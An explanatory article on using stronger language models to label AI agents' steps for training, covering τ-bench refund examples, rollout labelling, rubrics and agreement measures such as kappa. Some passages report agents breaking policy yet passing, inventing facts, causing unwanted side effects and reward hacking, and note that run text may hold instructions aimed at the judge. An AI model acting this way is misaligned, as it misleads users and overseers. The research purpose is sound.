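# Language models as annotators of AI agents' steps, and how well their labels match experts' judgement

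## What step labels are for and who can supply them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many turns, calling a tool such as a search engine or a company's database, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Developers improve agents by training them on records of earlier runs, so they need to know which runs, and which steps within a run, were good. Experts can judge every step, but they are slow and expensive, so many developers use a second language model instead, usually one stronger than the agent in training. This second model is called a judge or annotator model. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well such a model's labels for agents match the labels experts would give.

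### A refund, step by step

A task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used customer-service benchmark, illustrates the steps an annotator might label. A customer, played by another language model, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent can do only one, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both sums. In a good run, the agent might look up the order and find that the bottle cost $54.04. It would then check the cheaper bed and chair and calculate that the exchange saves $41.64. Next, it would tell the customer both sums, explain that only one request is possible and ask for confirmation. The customer would choose the return, and the agent would call the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and the customer's credit card.

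The full record of such a run, called a trajectory, consists of the task, the agent's messages and actions, and the replies from the customer and the database. A step is one agent turn in the trajectory, usually a message or an action with its result. Research groups define steps slightly differently, so step counts from different datasets are not directly comparable. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) counts each call to the model or to a tool as a separate unit, while *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts only the assistant's messages.

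An outcome label is a judgement on whether the whole run achieved the task. In τ-bench, a program gives the run a 1 if the final database matches the one correct end state and the agent's messages contain the required sums, and a 0 otherwise. A step label is a judgement on a single step. Fan and colleagues use three values: +1 for a step that is correct and moves the task forward, 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, and −1 for a step that is wrong or harmful. In the refund run, looking up the order gets +1, a message that only repeats the request gets 0, and telling the customer that the bottle cost $45.04 gets −1.

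### What an outcome label leaves out

Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can score 1 under their own scoring even if it issues the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy. Correct steps in failed runs are at least as common. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Fan and colleagues' human annotators marked 47.3% of the steps in failed runs as correct and 8.0% of the steps in successful runs as wrong. If anything, the first figure is low, because their labelling rule also counts every later step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects it.

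The share of successful runs that contain a bad step is harder to determine, because it depends on what counts as bad. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found violations in 27% to 78% of τ-bench successes, depending on the agent. They used a language model to find the violations, which included forbidden actions, false statements about policy, invented flight details and wrong refund arithmetic. They then checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94%. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a higher rate, with at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs that had a perfect τ² score. Many of the violations it counts are minor, though. Across its wider set of runs, 449 of 723 violations consisted of sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn.

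By contrast, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in only 1 of 152 and 10 of 189 successes in two batches of τ² airline runs. This is because the outcome check compares databases, so an agent that writes something forbidden to the database usually fails the task as well. On AgentDojo, a different set of tool-use tasks, 71 of 570 successes contained a violation. Outcome labels therefore catch bad steps that affect the end state but miss others, such as a skipped confirmation or a false statement to the customer.

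For training, the larger loss is usually on the side of the failures. A common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and gives run *i* the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r* is the outcome. Every step in the run then receives that same score, as *My FAULT* (2026) explains. Suppose one of four refund runs succeeds. Each step of the successful run receives +1.73 and each step of the others −0.58, including the correct order lookups. If all four fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from any of them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made the same point about hard mathematics problems. Most attempts contain an error somewhere, so the news that an attempt failed carries little information. The location of the error carries much more.

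### What training does with step labels

The simplest use of step labels is choosing which runs an agent should imitate. A developer collects many runs, keeps the successful ones using outcome labels, and trains the agent to reproduce them. Step labels can be used before training to remove successful runs that contain a bad step. How much this helps depends on the task. In the counts above, it would remove about one in eight successful runs on AgentDojo and almost none on the airline tasks. According to *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, the useful information on the airline tasks is in the failed runs, and a developer can use it only with a training method that also learns from negative examples.

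A developer can also use step labels to train a process reward model, a model that scores new steps. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict after each step the probability that it is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a solution score of about 60%. Once trained, such a model can score any number of further runs. It can also guide an agent during a run. In *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the agent proposes several possible actions, the process reward model scores them, and the agent continues only from the best. Often, a language model already supplies the training labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on systems that search documents before answering, uses labels written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

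Finally, step labels can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that a good lookup earns credit even in a failed run. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) found 69 papers between January 2024 and July 2026 on how to divide credit among the parts of a run. Of all the uses for step labels, reward probably tolerates the fewest labelling errors. A mistaken label does limited harm in a set of runs to imitate, but an agent in reinforcement learning keeps adapting to whatever earns reward, including mistakes in the labels. *My FAULT* warns of this "reward hacking" with learned step rewards, and keeps the outcome as its trusted signal.

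### Labels from people

Large-scale step labelling began with mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. To join the main phase of the project, they had to label 30 test questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers later used hidden test questions to remove people whose quality had slipped. To limit the labelling needed, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, and the researchers mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, since the reward model had to be wrong about at least one step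 in those.

Labelling an agent's steps takes much longer than labelling the steps of a mathematical solution. A competent reader can check a line of mathematics on the spot, but an agent's step may be a mouse click whose meaning depends on forty earlier screenshots. For OSWorld-Pro, a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was achievable, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The 305 tasks took more than 5,000 person-hours.

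Annotation takes less of people's time if a model flags suspicious steps and people review only those. Pisupati and colleagues' reviewers needed about 20 minutes per τ-bench run this way, whereas fully annotating a run on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, takes about two hours. However, reviewers who see only the flagged steps can catch the model's false alarms but not the errors it missed.

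### Labels from rollouts

Rollout labelling, also called Monte Carlo estimation, needs no judge at all. The developer takes the run up to and including a given step, lets an agent continue from there several times, and counts how often it succeeds. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step!*, brought this to agents early on, in an online shop, a database environment and a simulated household. They define the reward of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ as

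$$r_s(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_o\big(u,e^{(i)}\big)$$

Here *u* is the task, $e^{(i)}$ is the run as completed by the *i*-th continuation, and $r_o$ is its outcome score between 0 and 1. The last step of a run takes the run's own outcome score. They used *N* = 5, so a step from which four continuations succeed and one fails scores 0.8. They then compared the agent's action with GPT-4's action at the same point in a successful run. If the agent's action scored lower by more than a set margin and its run also ended worse, they treated the action as a mistake and trained the agent to prefer GPT-4's course.

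The number estimates the chance of later success, not whether the step was right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trace much of the method's weakness to confusing the two. A continuation may recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one. In the refund task, if the agent issues the return without confirmation, the database is already in its correct final state, so all five continuations may well succeed, which would give the forbidden step a score of 1.0. A correct order lookup would score 0 if all five continuations failed because of later mistakes.

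Strict cut-offs can still mislabel steps. One common rule, which Zhang and colleagues tested with eight continuations, counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. If an agent recovers from a certain mistake only one time in five, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight continuations will succeed and the rule will label the mistake as correct. Averages over few continuations are also noisy. With five continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

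Xi and colleagues would reply that, for agents, the chance of success is close to what we want to measure. Many actions are not clearly right or wrong. A web agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back", and one that leaves the page to log in has a good reason to move away from its goal. They therefore score a step by the chance of success after it, and by how much that chance changed from the step before. This is reasonable when only the outcome matters, but it does not help when rules govern how the agent gets there, as in the refund, or when an action cannot be undone. The work required is another obstacle, as Xi and colleagues themselves stress. Running five continuations from every step but the last of a 55-step run, the average length in OSWorld-Pro, takes 270 partial runs, and each must start with the environment restored to exactly the state it was in at that step.

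### Labels from a stronger model

An annotator model reads the run and writes the labels directly, so it can in principle flag the missing confirmation whatever happened afterwards. It is usually called "stronger" than the agent, which can refer to several different advantages.

The annotator model may be more capable in general. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model to label solutions for training small ones, so that they didn't have to pay for more human labels. The small models' base models had been pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. However, the large model had learned from the human labels in PRM800K, whereas many of today's annotator models work from written instructions alone. The annotator may also have more time to reason. Pisupati and colleagues found that more capable judges and more reasoning effort both raised agreement with people.

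Alternatively, the judge may have more information than the agent did. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge runs by several agents, including GPT-5. In that case, the judge differed from the agent in having access to the shop's policy, information about the correct solution and the complete transcript. CriticSearch, a method described in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), likewise gives its judge the finished run and the reference answer. That paper's own judge can also draw on the environment. It picks out a stretch of the run that looks decisive, and fresh continuations from that point then determine how much credit the stretch gets.

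Such access can also mislead. Lightman and colleagues gave their human labellers the final answer to each problem but withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing them towards one path, and a model given a reference solution could plausibly be biased in the same way. Not every annotator model has these advantages. The judges in the study by Pisupati and colleagues received only what the agent had at each step, while the people who checked them could read the whole run.

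The main reason to use a model anyway is that it costs less. Wang and colleagues spent about $250 running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning effort over all 305 OSWorld-Pro tasks, or about 80 cents for a task that takes a person 5 to 20 hours. With savings that large, developers will use model-written labels wherever they can defend them, so they need to know when a stronger model's step labels can acceptably replace those of experts.

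## How a stronger model labels an agent's steps

Before a model can label an agent's steps, the developer must record the agent's runs in a readable form, choose the possible labels, write criteria for each, and decide how much of the run the model will see. The model then labels the steps, and the developer combines the labels and discards the doubtful ones. Several of these choices change the labels even when the model makes no mistakes.

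### Recording the run

Agent logs are rarely a clean list of steps. Many agent programs resend the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so the logs contain overlapping requests. *ClawGym* (2026), a framework for training agents, reconstructs each run by grouping requests that begin with the same messages and joining the turns that follow.

The developer also has to decide how finely to divide the run into steps. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reads six log formats and turns each run into a list in which a step can contain smaller steps. In one example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, a coordinating agent asks a worker agent whether Bill McCutcheon is an actor. The worker reasons that he is a software engineer and then answers "yes", which happens to be right. An annotator who treats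 the whole reply as one step sees a correct answer, but splitting it into rounds of thinking and searching reveals a round that is plainly wrong. The software makes this split automatically and requests labels only for the smallest units, so that no part of the run gets two labels.

When the agent works on a computer desktop, a judge needs screenshots as well as text. In OSWorld-Pro, each step has a screenshot, the agent's reasoning, a description of the action in words and the code that carried it out. A reader can learn very little from a line such as "click(125, 61)", so Wang and colleagues drew the click onto the screenshot for both human and model judges. Fan and colleagues' runs contain only text. They numbered every message and gave the model a list of the ones to label, along with the definitions of the agent's tools.

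Some runs should be removed before annotation. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, first discards runs ruined by anti-bot blocks, network failures or frozen sessions, so that a "fail" means that the agent failed. The drawback is that the labels then don't cover how the agent coped with a broken website. Runs also contain text from web pages and customers, some of which may look like instructions to the annotator. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude to annotate failed runs, under a protocol that treated everything in a run as data and never as instructions.

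### Choosing the labels

When the only labels are right and wrong, it is unclear how to label wasted effort. Earlier in the HotpotQA run, a worker searches four times and returns Charlie Chaplin, then searches four more times and returns Marlon Brando. In Huang and colleagues' example, both replies get the same "no" as the false check on McCutcheon. Yet when they had a model propose a labelling scheme, one of its rules was to "pick No only if you can see a clear mistake". An annotator who followed that rule might well label the fruitless searches as right.

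The three-way scheme from Fan and colleagues labels such cases 0, or neutral. This label covers a plan or summary that adds nothing new, and a reasonable attempt that fails for outside reasons, such as a valid web address that returns an error. If the agent then repeats the failed call unchanged, the repeat gets −1. Breaking a rule in the agent's instructions also gets −1, but the annotator's prompt lists exceptions, including sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Most of the violations in *Willful Disobedience* were of this kind, so the two projects would label many identical steps differently.

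A neutral label is hard to assign because it depends on the step's purpose. Fan and colleagues note that models have trouble distinguishing acceptable exploration (0) from redundant attempts (−1) and from a search that needs to be exhaustive (+1).

Another approach is to split the judgement into separate questions. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this for steps in mathematical reasoning in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the annotator. The model first rates a step's validity as valid, minor issue or invalid. It then rates the step's local progress as substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful. A step is positive if it makes substantial progress and has at most a minor issue. It is negative if it is invalid, harmful or clearly repetitive. All other steps are neutral.

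The same two questions would suit the refund task from the previous section. A needless second lookup of the same order is valid but makes minimal progress, whereas quoting $45.04 for a $54.04 bottle is invalid. A single label can hide that difference. A developer who has both answers can always merge them later, but the merging rule needs care. In this prompt, "minimal" progress includes mostly repetitive steps and counts as neutral if it is harmless, but a clearly repetitive step counts as negative, so the second lookup could get either label.

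OSWorld-Pro labels a step by answering four questions in a fixed order: which subgoal the step targets, if any, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step advances it, and whether the step completes it. If the step targets no subgoal, the other three answers are all "no". If the subgoal is infeasible, the step can't advance or complete it. For example, an agent that has to add a slide to the end of a presentation might click "New Slide". The step targets the slide subgoal, which is feasible, and if the click creates the slide, the step advances and completes the subgoal. If the agent later checks that the slide is there, that step usually counts as no progress.

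These questions are good for measuring how far an agent got, but they don't cover whether a step was wrong, so a harmless check and a destructive click can both be labelled "no progress". The judge also always picks the subgoal first, and if it picks the wrong one, its remaining answers will be about the wrong subgoal.

### When one mistake leads to another

Agents often build on their own mistakes, so a label scheme needs a rule for the steps that follow one. Under Fan and colleagues' error-propagation rule, a mistake gets −1, and so do later steps that depend on it, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. The alternative is to judge each step independently, given what the agent believed at the time. A seven-step refund run shows how much the labels differ under the two rules.

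| Step | What the agent does | Judged independently | With propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's account | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Opens an older order instead of the one the customer named | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Reads the bottle's price there and works out the refund | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Tells the customer the sum and asks for confirmation | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | Notices the wrong order number, says so and opens the right order | +1 | +1 |
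| 6 | Gives the correct sum and asks again | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | Issues the return once the customer agrees | +1 | +1 |

Six of the seven steps are good under the independent rule and four under propagation. Two annotators who correctly apply different rules therefore agree on only five steps, or 71%. A developer who compares a model following one rule with experts following the other will underestimate how well the model labels steps.

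The choice also affects training. If an agent's reward were the sum of its step labels, this run would earn +5 under the independent rule and +1 under propagation. Fan and colleagues argue that propagation keeps agents from earning undeserved credit for steps that rest on a mistake, and that it makes annotators more consistent. There are also good arguments against it. The agent did the sum in step 3 correctly with the price it had, and a penalty there could teach it that correct arithmetic is wrong. Propagation also multiplies the annotator's own mistakes, because a model that wrongly rejects step 2 will probably reject steps 3 and 4 as well.

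Fan and colleagues tested the rule by using step labels to pick the best of eight attempts at tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. The annotator model first kept the attempts it judged successful, then chose among them by their step labels. Without propagation, the share of correct picks fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode, the share rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues conclude that propagation helps when the annotator is good enough to trace which steps depend on which. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the percentages are all consistent with a test of 53 tasks, which would make the differences seven, three and two tasks.

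### Rubrics and the Universal Verifier

General definitions of +1 and −1 leave the annotator to work out what a particular task requires. A rubric spells out those requirements as a written list of criteria, and developers increasingly have a model write one for each task. *ClawTrack* (2026), for example, uses task-specific rubrics to score every turn on four dimensions. The most detailed account of what can go wrong is *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) by Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, who built a judge for web agents called the Universal Verifier at Microsoft Research.

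The Universal Verifier scores criteria rather than every step. It returns a process score for how well the agent worked, a yes-or-no outcome for whether the user got what they wanted, and a list of failures with the step at which each occurred. The process score is

$$P=\frac{\sum_{i} e_i}{\sum_{i} m_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion *i* and $m_i$ is the most it could have earned. Both sums cover only the criteria that apply to the run. To turn the score into a pass or fail, Rosset and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8.

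In the first stage, the model writes the rubric from the task alone, without seeing the run. Early rubrics often contained demands that the user never made. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its artists on Spotify. The early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. When the model wrote and scored the rubric in one call, it also tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had already done.

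Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, if a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the agent can't report one when there is no direct flight. The rubric marks this criterion as conditional, and if the condition is false, the criterion counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction.

**Double penalties.** If one criterion is to identify the right neighbourhood and the next is to find hotels there, an agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood loses points twice for one mistake. The Universal Verifier therefore scores each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had. In one run, an agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname and wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth. This is the opposite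 of Fan and colleagues' rule, and it makes sense here because the separate outcome label still marks the wrong answer as a failure. A developer who trained on the process score alone would not have that safeguard.

A judge can miss evidence in a long run, which can have hundreds of screenshots, because the one that matters may be anywhere among them. Earlier judges passed many screenshots to the model at once or looked only at the last few. The Universal Verifier uses one model call per screenshot to score its relevance to every criterion, then keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If a screenshot scores above 7 for a criterion, the system can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. When scores tie, it prefers the later screenshot, which is more likely to show the current state of the page.

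The model scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text actions alone and then with the selected screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claimed. Differences between the two scores help to expose invented facts. One agent reported that a model had improved image captioning by 6.2%, when the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. Rosset and colleagues worried that a judge given screenshots from the start might use them to fill in claims for which the agent had no basis.

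An agent blocked by something outside its control, such as a login wall, a CAPTCHA or a sold-out product, can still get full process credit if it reports the problem clearly, even though the outcome is a failure. It loses process points for wrong choices, invented information and skipped steps. It also loses points for giving up after a single failed attempt, so the judge has to decide how hard the agent should have tried.

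A rubric can't list in advance every side effect, meaning an action by the agent that nobody wanted, so the labelling model looks for these in a separate pass after scoring the rubric. For example, one agent was asked to compare shipping options for a car part at two shops, but it also put the part in the shopping cart. Side effects like this almost always make the outcome a failure, but they lower the process score only in proportion to the harm.

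Judging a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, and the system contains about 2,000 lines of prompts. Its verdicts match people's about as often as people's match each other. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement over 32 successive versions. They based this estimate on the order in which they made their changes rather than on removing one part at a time, so it is only a rough guide to which parts another team should copy.

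### What the annotator model sees

Later steps can show whether an earlier step was useful. A search may look pointless until the agent uses its result ten steps later. But later steps can also make a reasonable step look foolish. If the customer has two orders with a water bottle and hasn't said which one they mean, opening the more recent order is sensible, even if the customer then asks for the other. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who learn how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites reports of similar shifts in language models.

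Fan and colleagues show the annotator model the whole run but instruct it to judge each step only on the information available at that point. Hiding the later steps is a stronger safeguard. The GPT-5.6 prompt for mathematics does this by including only the problem, the reasoning so far and one candidate step. The drawback for agents is that the judge has to read much more. In a 55-step run, a judge that gets a fresh call for each step reads 1 + 2 + … + 55 = 1,540 steps in total, 28 times as many as a judge that reads the run once.

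Wang and colleagues moved in stages from many calls to a single request. At first they made a separate yes-or-no call for each pair of step and subgoal, which took about 500 calls for an average OSWorld-Pro run just to find the targeted subgoals. They then went through the steps in order and gave the judge a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. Finally, they put everything into one request, because the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier calls. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size, which could reach 500 megabytes.

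Rosset and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite and split the screenshots up, arguing that too many at once overload the model. The two teams used different models and tasks, and neither compared the two designs directly. The number of screenshots needed also depends on what the judge has to produce, since labelling every step requires the whole sequence, while a verdict on three criteria may need only ten screenshots.

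**The final outcome** indicates whether a run is likely to contain a serious mistake. But a judge that knows the outcome may find every step of a failed run suspicious and every step of a successful one fine, so that the step labels mostly repeat the outcome label. Fan and colleagues withhold the outcome from their model, which predicts it only after labelling all the steps. A judge given only the outcome can't see mistakes made during the run, which are the subject of *trajectory-judge* (2026).

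**A reference solution** supplies facts that the judge may not be able to work out, such as the correct order number or refund, but it risks biasing the judge towards one route, which Lightman and colleagues wanted to avoid. Fan and colleagues nevertheless gave their human annotators the official solutions and labels from three language models, because the more complex tasks had proved hard to label consistently. To check whether the models' labels had swayed the annotators, they had a separate group label 100 runs again without seeing those labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, while the original annotators had agreed with each other on 89.1%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier. However, one would also expect a five-point gap if the original annotators agreed more often because they had seen the same suggestions.

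A developer can instead give the judge evidence from the environment. In the refund task, the agent's message that the return has gone through doesn't prove that the database changed. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, the judge receives the completion criteria and a record of what changed in the database. The human annotators received the same material. In AgentProcessBench, by contrast, people had official solutions that the models they were checking did not have.

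*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that rely on what the developer supplies from judges that collect missing evidence themselves, by opening files, querying databases or visiting live pages before they decide. According to the survey, a judge without the necessary facts relies on its own assumptions and may reject a valid approach because it is unfamiliar. Access to the environment doesn't remove other biases. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes how a false hint given before the judging starts can still reverse the verdict.

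**The agent's reasoning** shows what an action was for. In one OSWorld-Pro run, the agent double-clicks near the top left of the screen and writes in its reasoning that it needs to open the server folder. Without that sentence, a judge might struggle to tell which subgoal the click served. In the HotpotQA run, the mistake about McCutcheon appears only in the worker's reasoning.

But an agent's reasoning can also lead a judge to believe that a step achieved what the agent intended, even when it didn't. People can be misled in the same way. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators at first credited an agent searching for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 within certain limits, because it had set all the right filters, even though a cheaper car was visible in the results. It is probably best to show the reasoning as evidence of what the agent was trying to do, and to rely on tool results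 and screenshots for what it did.

### From verdicts to a set of labels

Most annotator prompts require reasons as well as labels. Fan and colleagues have the model analyse the steps one by one before giving its labels in a fixed format. The GPT-5.6 prompt for mathematics requires a justification of two to four sentences that refers to specific claims in the step, but the model writes it after the label. The model has already done some hidden reasoning by then, so the justification may not be what produced the label.

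Justifications still make labels easier to check. Two PhD students reviewed 200 of these GPT-5.6 labels along with the model's justifications, and both accepted 86.5% of them. Reading a fluent justification probably makes a reviewer more likely to accept a label, so this figure doesn't measure how often the students would have chosen the same label unaided.

A model may also ignore some of the rules in a long prompt. Rosset and colleagues let an AI research agent improve the Universal Verifier's prompts, and one of its useful changes was a compulsory field in which the judge had to check certain rules by name before giving its verdict. Automatic checks on the output are simpler, but they can find a missing field and not a wrong judgement. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude received the protocol, a list of fields and one finished example, and all 96 of its records passed an automatic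 check of format and vocabulary. Claude rated its confidence as low for only two records, so the ratings were not much help in finding doubtful cases.

A developer can also combine several verdicts. Running the same model several times reduces random variation. The Universal Verifier can repeat its later stages and take the median process score and the majority outcome. However, Rosset and colleagues trace much of the variation between runs to the writing of the rubric, which happens before those stages, so repeating them doesn't reduce that variation.

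Wang and colleagues decided against repeated judging because their judge's average score varied by no more than 0.6 percentage points over three runs. This is a good reason for ranking agents but a weaker one for producing training data, because individual labels can change between runs even when the average stays the same.

Combining different models can help more, as long as they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 80%. *ReCast* (2026), which studies where failed runs went wrong, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each pick the step they judged to have caused the failure. The vote was unanimous in 766 of 1,496 runs and two to one in another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384. This focuses human effort on runs where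 the models disagree, but it can't reveal when all three chose the same wrong step.

People can instead review every run. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then read each complete run, checked the evidence and settled every label. This takes far more work than reviewing only disputed runs, but the reviewers can find mistakes that the model missed.

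The last stage is filtering. *ClawGym* removed runs with unsupported tools and kept only those above a set score, which left about 24,500 for training. The mathematics project dropped every neutral step and kept a point in the reasoning only if it had at least one positive and one negative continuation. This suits a method that learns from contrasts, but it leaves only the clearest labels, so any accuracy measured on them will overstate how well the annotator performs. Discarding every step on which the judges disagree has the same effect. Those are often the steps where the agent most needs a correct label, which is a good reason to send them to a person instead.

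## How agreement with experts is measured

To check whether a judge's labels are good enough, a developer asks experts to label a sample of the same steps and compares the two sets of labels. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of steps on which the judge and the expert gave the same label. Fan and colleagues call this step accuracy and pool the steps from all runs, so a 50-step run counts ten times as much as a 5-step run.

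Percentage agreement can make a useless judge look good. Suppose an expert labels 90 of 100 steps as correct and 10 as incorrect. A judge that labels every step as correct agrees with the expert 90% of the time but finds none of the errors. Its score equals the base rate, the share of steps that are correct. In AgentProcessBench, where roughly 63% of steps are correct, the same judge would score about 63%. Percentages from datasets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

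### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement two annotators would reach by chance, if each used the labels in the same proportions as before but assigned them at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. To get $p_e$, multiply the two annotators' shares for each label and add up the products. In the example, the expert calls 90% of steps good and the judge calls 100% good:

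$$p_e=0.90\times1.00+0.10\times0.00=0.90,\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.90-0.90}{1-0.90}=0$$

A kappa of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, so the judge that passes everything gets the score it deserves.

The formula also works backwards. Fan and colleagues give a kappa of 0.767 for their annotators' 89.1% agreement, but not the chance agreement. Rearranging gives

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.891-0.767}{1-0.767}\approx0.53$$

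Random labelling would have produced agreement on about 53% of steps. The annotators agreed on 89.1%, which is 77% of the way from chance to full agreement, a kappa of 0.77. If both had instead called 90% of steps good and 10% bad, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 89.1% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.39.

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when errors are very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule violations by coding agents, reports kappas near or below zero for several judges that agreed with people on most runs. If a person and a judge each flag 2 of 100 runs, with no overlap, they agree on 96% of runs. The agreement expected by chance is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement next to the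 chance-corrected figures.

Reporting both raw agreement and kappa is sensible, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the low kappa as an artefact. The judge in this example missed both violations, and its 96% agreement comes entirely from runs that neither party flagged. Two violations are too few to show whether the judge can find any, so more need to be collected. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, which suggests that some of them were real mistakes by the judges.

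### Wrongly accepted steps and false alarms

Neither percentage agreement nor kappa shows in which direction a judge errs. For that, a developer needs two separate rates:

$$\text{wrongly accepted}=\frac{\text{bad steps the judge passes}}{\text{all bad steps}},\qquad \text{false alarms}=\frac{\text{good steps the judge rejects}}{\text{all good steps}}$$

The expert's labels determine which steps count as good or bad. The table adds two more judges to the example of 90 good and 10 bad steps. The strict judge finds most of the bad steps but also rejects many good ones, while the lenient judge rejects almost no good steps but misses half of the bad ones.

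| | Passes everything | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad steps found, of 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Good steps rejected, of 90 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 86% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Wrongly accepted steps | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| False alarms | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% | 74% |

Macro-F1 builds on precision and recall. For bad steps, recall is the share of bad steps that the judge finds, and precision is the share of its rejections that are right. The strict judge has a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%, since only 8 of its 20 rejections are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

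$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

This gives the strict judge an F1 of 0.53 on bad steps and 0.92 on good ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, here 0.73, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Neutral steps make up only about 5% of AgentProcessBench, but they would count for a third of a three-label macro-F1.

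F1 is also useful for researchers who don't want to treat the human label as the truth. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes a measure for this purpose, percent positive agreement, which has the same formula as F1. F1 therefore stays the same if the judge and the expert swap places, as does kappa. The rates of wrongly accepted steps and false alarms change, because calculating them assumes that the expert is right.

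Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on good steps and its accuracy on bad steps. It is the only overall score in the table that is higher for the strict judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real case, in which 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge found 76% of the violations and a second found 57%, but the second scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1.

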